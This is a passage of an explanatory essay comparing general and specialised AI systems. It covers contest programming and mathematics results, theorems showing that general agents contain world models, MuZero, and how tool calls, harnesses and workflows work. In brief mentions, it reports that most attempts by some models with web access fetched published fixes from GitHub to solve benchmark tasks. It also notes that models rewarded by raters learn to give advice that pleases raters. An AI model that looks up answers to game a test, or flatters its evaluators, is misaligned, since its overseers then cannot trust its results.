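3. The pipeline ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
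4. It ranked the clusters, using a learned estimate of each program's quality and penalties for failed tests and earlier submissions. The engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from previous years.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

This earned 213 points, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written far better programs than its contest score suggests, but they were difficult to identify.

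OpenAI gave o3 each complete problem statement in a single prompt. It sampled 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. o3 scored 395.64 points, enough for a gold medal within the normal limit of 50 submissions.

The Codeforces ratings allow a more detailed comparison, because OpenAI also rated the intermediate versions.

| System | Rating | Gain over the row above |
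|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 122 |
| o3, without the procedure | 2724 | 510 |

Specialisation, through extra training and the selection procedure, raised o1's rating by 541 points. The simple filter on public tests contributed more than half of this gain. o3's rating was another 510 points higher. Under the Codeforces rating formula, a contestant with that lead should beat the other about 95 per cent of the time.

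Part of the explanation is that o3 tested its own work. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow to submit but easy to get right. o3 then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In one example that OpenAI published, it tested its solution on random strings of at most four letters. o3 developed this habit during reinforcement learning without anyone designing it, presumably because programs that had passed such a check earned rewards more often. The engineers' pipeline for o1-ioi also compared the outputs of programs, but only after the model had finished writing them. Because o3 makes the comparison while it is still working, it has a chance to repair the program if the results differ.

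The comparison doesn't isolate generality, however, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. The version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems was also newer than the one rated on Codeforces and had more recent training data, although that data ended before the contest and OpenAI found no sign that the problems had leaked. OpenAI did not report results for o3 with o1-ioi's pipeline, or for o1-ioi with as much training as o3. And o3 was presumably trained on a great deal of programming as well. The experiment shows that further training can make a hand-built procedure unnecessary, but not that a general model beats a specialised one given the same effort.

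Hand-built procedures can still add a great deal to a general model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on the problems of the 2025 olympiad. The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, and selecting among them at random scored 300.10 points. The paper's own method grouped programs by behaviour, as OpenAI's had, and then held a tournament in which the model judged pairs of programs. It scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule used for o3, scored 277.36, worse than random selection. The contest and the model were different from o3's, but this result makes it unlikely that o3 owed its success to a clever selection rule.

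The number of attempts also greatly affects how good a model looks. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three olympiad tasks, with one answer per run and no feedback from tests. Its average score was below the gold medallists' on all three tasks and above the average contestant's on only one. The contestants could make up to 50 submissions per task and learned the result of each. The study is therefore better evidence of the value of testing and revising than of the model's limits.

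### Mathematics, from formal proofs to single prompts

In mathematics, the specialised systems were closer to AlphaZero than o1-ioi was. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof used a version of AlphaZero's learning method, with proofs in place of games. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Both systems included language models, so neither learned entirely from scratch, but they could not do tasks outside mathematics.

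A year later, general models did better. Scientific American describes OpenAI's entry for the 2025 olympiad as a general-purpose reasoning model. The Decoder reports that it read the problems in ordinary language, worked only in text and solved five of the six without training aimed specifically at the olympiad. An experimental language model from Google solved the same five. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that these five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. The medals were therefore weak evidence of progress in ability, but better evidence of a change in method, since nobody had to translate the problems or build a separate system for geometry. Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored all 42 points on the 2026 problems without tools.

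General models then moved from competition problems to research. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built software to guide it through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem. Later that summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model made advances on ten more open problems, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. The tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

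On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by another unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Most of the results were general proofs, which a system can't find by trying one case after another, and 21 per cent were counterexamples. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

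People no longer had to translate the problem into formal language or build a system for it; they only had to write a request. It is unclear how much guidance the requests contained, since Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The model reportedly made progress on only about one problem in ten, but that is a remarkable success rate for open research problems, and a single system achieved it across most broad areas of mathematics.

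Like o3, the later systems had more computation and newer methods. Developers could presumably also have built a much stronger AlphaProof by 2026. The results show that specialisation is no longer necessary for research mathematics, but not that it has become useless.

### Fields without an answer key

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a numerical answer, run a program or verify a formal proof. A sceptic can therefore object that general reasoning models are general only in their knowledge, and reason well mainly where developers could reward their reasoning automatically. Experts quoted by The Decoder in 2025 raised a similar doubt about how far the olympiad result would apply to other fields.

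In the sandwich shop example, a program can check whether the agent calculated the best order correctly, but it can't easily check whether a cheaper sandwich will drive customers away, since the answer may take months to appear and depends on many other things. Developers can instead reward the model for advice that people rate highly, but the model then learns to give advice that raters like, which is not always good.

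Some evidence does point to transfer. OpenAI tested its reasoning models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that are closer to an engineer's daily work than contest puzzles are. An early version of o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, without the special selection methods used for the olympiad. But these problems are still similar to contest puzzles, since both involve programming and use tests to check whether a solution works.

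Proofs in ordinary language are a little harder to check. A program can't grade them by comparing a final number with an answer key, so former olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's in 2025. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* presents the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that are hard to verify. Research proofs can be even harder to check. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems and judged at least five likely to be correct. It initially thought a sixth was too, but changed its mind after official commentary and further analysis by others. Even so, mathematicians can usually agree in the end on whether a proof works, while people may never reach that kind of agreement about a business plan.

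Laboratory science is a more demanding case. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,116 questions that require a model to draw conclusions from experimental evidence, such as spectra, microscope images and tables of measurements. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent. Extra training on scientific material was evidently no substitute for a strong general model, although the comparison is uneven because all four specialised models belong to one family, while the general group includes the leading commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9 per cent, and access to tools raised the best result to only 56.1 per cent. Han and colleagues found that models often struggled to keep their conclusions within what the evidence supported, which is a weakness in reasoning more than a lack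 of facts.

Results on puzzles are mixed. Kaliaperumal reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, when the previous record was 7.8 per cent. On Witness, an independent set of puzzles, there was no statistically significant difference between it and two rival models. Kaliaperumal considers this consistent with training on material similar to ARC-AGI-3. If so, part of the apparent gain in general reasoning came from practice at one type of puzzle.

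None of these results separates the effect of training on checkable problems from the effects of broader knowledge, a larger model or practice on similar tasks. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of them trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, on work such as negotiating with a supplier or interpreting an ambiguous experiment. For now, the evidence for general knowledge is much stronger than the evidence for equally general reasoning. A developer who puts a reasoning model in charge of a shop can expect it to understand a supplier's email and get the arithmetic right, but has less reason to trust its judgement about whether customers will like a new sandwich.

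## Does a general agent need a model of its environment?

To judge whether customers will like a new sandwich, an agent has to predict what will happen if the shop starts selling it. A world model is a representation that predicts what will follow from an action in a given state. AlphaZero has a perfect world model because its designers gave it the rules of each game. Nobody can write down the rules of a sandwich shop, so an agent running the shop must either learn a model or act without one.

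The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent systems don't need a model of their environment, because the world is its own best model. He thought intelligent behaviour could come from a loop of sensing and acting, with no explicit internal representation of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a limit to this approach. If an agent is competent at enough long tasks, its choices alone contain the information needed to reconstruct how its environment works.

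### The theorem

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, with no reward or score. The entry P_ss′(a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier. If a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7 whenever the shop places an order, 0.7 is one entry in the table.

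In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of this table with a known limit on its error. Other researchers use the term much more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among world models, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is an ordered sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

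Even a perfect agent will sometimes fail if the environment involves chance, so the theorem defines competence relative to the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time at a goal that the best policy would reach 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

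For any such agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 51 is at most about 0.105, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. With goals about ten times longer, at depth 501, the maximum error falls to about 0.033, roughly a third as large.

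Long goals can make up for a poor success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does so for all goals up to depth 501, the error is at most 0.1, slightly better than the guarantee for the much more reliable agent at depth 51.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a supplier goes bankrupt with probability 0.01, the permitted error at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice that probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating the bankruptcy as impossible.

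### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof treats the agent's first action as a bet. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the supplier delivers on time, but can only set goals for the agent and watch what it does. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

1. take action A first, and then receive at most k on-time deliveries from 25 orders; or
2. take action B first, and then receive more than k on-time deliveries from 25 orders.

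The agent has to place the 25 orders either way, and it cannot make the supplier more punctual. Its only real decision is the first action, and its best choice is to bet on the more likely outcome.

If k is 5 and the supplier is fairly reliable, more than 5 on-time deliveries are almost certain, so the agent takes action B. If k is 24, it takes action A. The agent switches somewhere between these values, and the switching point reveals the probability. With a true probability of 0.7, the chance of more than 17 on-time deliveries is 0.512 and the chance of more than 18 is 0.341. An agent that always picks the likelier alternative therefore switches to A at k = 18. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 18, divides by 25 and gets 0.70.

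An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely alternative if its chance is at least nine tenths of the other's. At k = 17 the chances are 0.488 and 0.512, so it may switch there, which would give an estimate of 0.66. It can't switch any earlier or later, because at 16 and 18 one alternative is about twice as likely as the other. The error in this example is therefore at most 0.04, compared with the theorem's general limit of 0.097.

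Each order adds two sub-goals, placing it and getting the specified outcome, and the opening bet adds one more. A goal with 25 orders therefore has depth 51, and one with 250 orders has depth 501. The observer can reconstruct the whole table by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. The agent only has to be competent at the goals the observer sets, which are a small part of all goals up to that depth.

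### Immediate goals

The formula gives no useful limit at n = 1, and a second theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that no better proof could give one. The theorem covers agents that are optimal for every goal they must reach with their next step, but only for those goals. Such an agent's choices put no limits on any single transition probability.

Suppose the agent must choose the supplier more likely to deliver on time tomorrow. If it chooses the first of two suppliers, the observer learns that the first is at least as reliable as the second, but not how reliable either is. Their probabilities of delivering on time might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. The agent only needs to know which supplier is better to make this choice, whereas the bets on 25 deliveries required it to know how good one supplier was.

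This second theorem depends on goals that the agent either reaches or misses. When payoffs vary in size, even a one-step decision can reveal a probability. If a seller is known to order optimally and orders 90 sandwiches at the shop's original prices, we can infer that demand has a 0.4 chance of being 90 or less. If the seller ordered optimally at every combination of prices, the orders would reveal the entire distribution of demand. The number of different questions the agent must be able to answer therefore matters more than the length of the task, and using long goals is one way to increase that number.

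### Agents that fail some goals completely

Real agents are often good at most tasks of a certain length but very bad at a few. Such agents can violate the theorem's assumption, because a single goal at which the agent always fails raises δ to 1 and makes the limit on the error useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether the observer's procedure still works for these agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state.

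The agents gathered experience by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount. A simplified version of the procedure then gave them goals of various depths and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. The estimates were fairly accurate even though every agent failed some goals completely. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

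Raising the depth to 600 improved the last figure only to 0.031. The remaining error probably comes from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. With that many trials, its own estimate of a probability of 0.2 would be off by about 0.03 on average.

However, the experiment doesn't test Brooks's position, because these agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience. It shows that an observer can recover a model from an imperfect agent's choices when the agent has one. A harder test would apply the same procedure to agents trained without any explicit model.

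### MuZero and the single goal

A narrow optimiser has far fewer choices to make than a general agent. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward function reveals about an unknown environment. For someone who starts from complete ignorance, a policy over N states and m actions reveals exactly N log m bits, because it picks one action in each state and all m were equally likely to be optimal. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 independent entries, so the policy supplies an average of about a fortieth of a bit for each.

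A system with a single goal can still have a world model. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes how MuZero replaces the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on with three learned functions. The first turns an observation, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero searches ahead by applying the second function repeatedly.

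Training compares the model's predictions with what happened over the next K = 5 steps of a real game:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the current position and the five steps after it. At each of these, lʳ measures the gap between the observed reward u and the predicted reward r, lᵛ the gap between the later outcome z and the predicted value v, and lᵖ the gap between the search's move proportions π and the predicted probabilities p. The last term discourages large parameters, as in AlphaZero. No term compares the hidden state with the real board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict reward, value and move choice.

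This was enough to match AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. MuZero also beat the best previous learning system on 42 of 57 Atari video games. But its model is only partly reliable. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the game Breakout, and compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors grew as the actions departed from MuZero's usual behaviour. The search still works because its move probabilities keep it mostly among actions for which the model is accurate.

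The theorem doesn't apply to MuZero, since a copy trained on Go pursues one goal and an observer can't set it another, such as betting on how many stones it will capture. Narrow optimisers can still have world models, as AlphaZero has one and MuZero learns one. They differ from general agents in how much the model has to cover. MuZero's model needs to be good only along the lines of play it tends to follow, whereas a new goal may take a general agent into almost any part of its environment.

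### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed the last two assumptions.

Randomness makes the agent's choices less informative. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action picks the better alternative half the time, so it achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choice reveals nothing about the environment. Cifuentes's result for randomised agents therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its limits on the error are looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limits are about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

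The result for partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Such an agent only has to know which opening bet is better. After placing the bet, it can wander at random until it happens to complete the required attempts, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead, and that a penalty for slowness might also make it false. This makes the extension less useful for a shop than it first appears, since an owner wants to see results quickly.

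Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The choice between "at most k of 25" and "more than k of 25" covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 33.5 million sequences. The observer can instead ask the agent to bet on one of just two sequences, such as three on-time deliveries in a row or ten late ones in a row, and vary the two numbers.

Competence at every goal is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that no fixed δ below 1 can hold at every depth for an agent that is less than optimal and chooses its actions only from the current state and the goal, because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent does 1 per cent worse than the best policy at a step it must repeat 100 times, its overall success rate is about 37 per cent of the best policy's. The original theorem still holds at any given depth, but it guarantees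 an accurate model only at large depths, where few agents will meet the competence assumption.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. Their method checks whether the agent bets well on a particular transition and guarantees an accurate model only for that transition. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent with incomplete knowledge found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions. When the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The method needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, to certify that transition, so it suits an audit in a simulator better than one in a working shop.

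### Language-model agents

A shop has no finite list of states, its suppliers and customers change, and its agent can observe sales but not demand. Neither the theorem nor its extension covers this case, so they don't prove that a language-model agent has an accurate model of the shop. They do make it hard to believe that an agent could be dependable across many long and varied tasks while knowing little about how its environment works. They also suggest that where nobody can learn how an environment behaves, as may be true of which sandwiches customers will want next year, no training will make an agent reliable at long plans that depend on that behaviour.

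The theorem concerns what information an agent contains, not how the agent uses it. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, since an observer could work out the probabilities from the entries, but nothing in the table would simulate a delivery. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that agents use a model to plan. The conference version of the paper is Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025). The later version's title replaces "need" with "contain", which fits the proof better. Brooks could accept the theorem and still argue that engineers shouldn't build explicit models.

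Language models can acquire such information from text, since predicting how a passage continues often requires some knowledge of an action's effects. Zhu points out that it can also require inferring an action from its effect or choosing an action. A model has to do the first to continue "the customers left because the café" and the second to continue "sales were falling, so the owner". This is not evidence that a model's estimate for any particular supplier is accurate.

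An agent's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what it knows. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent may therefore infer a false environment from its behaviour.

The theorem's goals also force the agent to bet before it has seen anything, while a real agent can often gather information first. To decide whether to rely on a supplier, the shop agent could search the mail for past orders and count the late deliveries. It could do well in any shop with good records, even if its language model had never encountered the supplier. The model would only need to have learned that such records exist, how to find them, and that a supplier who was often late last year will probably be late again.

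## What do tools and the software around the model add?

The shop agent can count a supplier's late deliveries only if it has a tool that reads the mail and a harness, the software around the model, that runs the tool. The model's prediction that the records exist is not enough.

An agent can gain new actions while it is working, because the model acts by writing text and a new action only needs some text to stand for it. If the shop's owner connects another tool in the afternoon, the model can use it on its next step. The agent can also write its own programs. A narrow optimiser can't gain new actions this way. Giving AlphaZero a new kind of move would mean changing its network and retraining it.

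### A tool call, step by step

Suppose the owner connects a program named `find_deliveries`, which looks up past deliveries. A call to it works like this:

1. The harness adds a description of the program to the prompt. The description contains a name, a sentence on what the program does, and a schema, which lists the inputs it accepts. Here the inputs are a supplier's name and a start date.
2. When the model needs the record, it writes a request in a set format, such as `find_deliveries(supplier="Harbour Foods", since="2026-09-01")`. Developers train models on many examples of such requests, so a model can usually write one for an unfamiliar tool.
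3. The harness recognises the format and checks the request against the schema and the agent's permissions.
4. The harness runs the program with these inputs.
5. It adds the output to the prompt as text, for instance "22 deliveries, 7 late", and the model continues from there.

If the model misspells an input or the program crashes, a well-built harness returns the error message so that the model can try again. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 configurations of models and harnesses, found that models start almost all repairs themselves, and that success often depends on whether the harness reports failures in a form the model can use.

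Tool descriptions take up space because the harness sends them again at every step. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this for three programming harnesses. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step, OpenCode 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, 800. A harness can instead hide its tools behind a search function, so the model reads a description only when it searches for one. But Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tried this on medical tasks and found that it could increase token use or reduce accuracy.

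### From single-purpose tools to a whole computer

`find_deliveries` is a single-purpose tool, so the owner can check exactly what it does and be confident that it won't do anything else. But somebody has to write each such tool, and adding more doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the web-hosting company Vercel cut one agent from 15 tools to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

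The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting tools. It specifies how a harness finds out which tools a service offers and how it calls them. A company that sells till software can write one MCP server, and any agent whose harness supports the protocol can use it. Without a standard, connecting 10 kinds of agent to 20 services could take 200 connectors. With MCP, it takes 10 clients and 20 servers. This makes new tools much easier to add, although an agent could do the same things through custom connectors. MCP also helps researchers keep the tools constant in a test. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a comparison that ran one model in six agent frameworks, all connected to the same MCP server.

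Code execution matters most in principle, because a general-purpose programming language can express any computation a computer can carry out. The agent's possible actions are no longer limited to a list that someone drew up. Suppose the owner asks whether Harbour Foods is late more often when it rains, and no existing tool answers this. The model can make the missing tool by writing a program that reads the delivery dates, downloads rainfall figures for the same days and compares wet days with dry ones. A program can also call other tools. To check 300 invoices, one script can open them all and return a short summary, so the model doesn't have to read 300 separate results.

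Cao describes such code as a transient product that the agent writes for one solution path and then discards. Some agents instead keep procedures that work. Hermes Agent, an open-source system from the company Nous Research, saves them as reusable "skills" and revises them when they later fall short, so its set of actions can grow from one job to the next. Code can't supply access, so no program will find the late deliveries if the agent can't reach the shop's records.

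The experiments consistently indicate that one general tool can replace many special ones, at least in programming. The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is a shell, while Claude Code also has tools for reading, searching and editing files. In Liu and Han's tests, the two harnesses' scores differed by 0.2 percentage points when averaged over four models and about 440 repair tasks. When Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on 45 hard repairs, so a strong model can apparently do much of this work by reading and editing files.

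Some programs have no interface that other software can call, so an agent has to operate them through the screen. In computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a given point or typing a word. The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. This process is slow but improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes.

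The number of actions available to a system is a poor measure of how much it can do. AlphaZero's list of moves has 4,672 entries, but they can only be used to play chess. A mouse and keyboard allow far fewer kinds of action, yet a long series of clicks and keystrokes can operate almost any program on the computer.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Developers often report a model's score on it both with and without tools. Except for those of Claude Mythos Preview, the figures below come from DeepSeek's description of its August 2026 model, which DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* reproduces with the scores of several rivals. The Claude Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's April 2026 report, as the web page *Humanity’s Last Exam* presents it.

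| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, with a fallback model | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |

Tools can change which model comes out ahead. DeepSeek's model is 7 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 without tools and 2 points ahead with them. How much tools add depends on the model's training. They raised the score of an earlier preview of the DeepSeek model by only 10.5 points, from 37.7 to 48.2 per cent. The August version has the same basic structure, but DeepSeek had greatly improved its abilities as an agent. It scored 5 points higher than the preview without tools and nearly 12 points higher with them.

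Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain with tools may come from having more room to work. The version with tools could search the web, open pages and run code, but it could also work through up to 3 million tokens, with the harness compressing the text every 50,000 tokens. Web access also lets a model look up the answers, so Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for cheating. These precautions were sensible, because in Liu and Han's early programming tests, where agents had web access, 71 per cent of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disconnected the agents from the web.

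The gain can be much larger when a task is awkward to do by reading alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 met the strict standard on 29.8 per cent of GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real PDF documents. The score rose to 72.7 per cent with an internal harness and to 87.6 per cent with Python tools. An exam question may need only knowledge and reasoning, which the model already has, but extracting exact figures from a long document is more like clerical work, which a short program does well.

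### What the harness does between tool calls

Wang and colleagues define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. At step t, the state sₜ contains everything the system has stored, including the history, files, any plan and the remaining budget. The harness then repeats two operations until T decides that the run is over:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) = U(sₜ, aₜ)

C selects the context cₜ, the part of the state sₜ that the model reads. The model then produces an action aₜ. U carries out the action, collects the result oₜ and updates the state. The model never has direct access to sₜ, so it can't use an email that C has left out. Much of the work on harnesses therefore concerns C.

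When a long job fills the context window and Codex condenses the older text, the summary may omit details that matter later, such as why an earlier repair failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a different method in Codex that gives the model a simple form of long-term memory. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the full text of earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

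A harness can also let the model start sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with a fresh context and a limited assignment. Claude Code uses them to search code or plan next steps. Triframe, a harness from the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses them before every action. One run gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

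*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such components one at a time, starting from mini-SWE-agent. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must write a whole program from scratch and can run a working copy of the original to see how it behaves. The table shows how many percentage points each component added for two models, which scored 42.88 and 45.14 per cent without any of them.

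| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents designed for this type of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

General-purpose sub-agents, such as those for designing the architecture or generating tests, also lowered the scores. A planning list helped slightly. Compression cut the text sent to the model by more than half but probably removed requirements that the agent still needed. The useful sub-agents mainly improved how the agent examined the original program. With all components in place, the agent made 43 test runs on that program in one task, down from 133, and the share of tests passed rose from 25 to 68 per cent. In another task, where the agent had started writing too soon, its test runs rose from 3 to 45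 and the share of tests passed rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

Retries caused one of the largest differences that Liu and Han observed. Qwen3.8-27B often reached the maximum length for a single response. When this happened in Claude Code, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response. All but one of these failed. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Raising the length limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

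### Workflows and agents

A system can use a language model and tools without being an agent in the full sense. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model carries out some of them. For example, a script could open the supplier's latest price list every Monday, ask a model to find the price of a sandwich, put that price into the newsvendor formula and send the order. The model makes this far more adaptable than the formula alone, because it can read a price list in almost any layout. But if the price has doubled, the workflow just orders fewer sandwiches, while an agent could decide to look for another supplier.

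With a weak model, fixed steps can work better than letting the model choose its own. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published results on software repair for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o solved 38.8 per cent of the problems in Agentless, a workflow that locates the fault, writes possible repairs and tests them, in that order. It solved 23.2 per cent in SWE-agent, where it chose its own steps. Later models need less guidance of this kind, much as o3 did not need the hand-built pipeline of o1-ioi. The survey reports scores of 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three agent harnesses, including 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three.

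These figures don't prove that agents are now better than workflows, because the survey gives no result for Claude Opus in Agentless. A workflow is also still cheaper and easier to test if the job is the same every time. Many designs combine the two. In a planner-then-executor harness, for example, the programmer fixes two phases, but the model writes the plan in the first and chooses the actions in the second.

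### Does the generality come from the model or the whole system?

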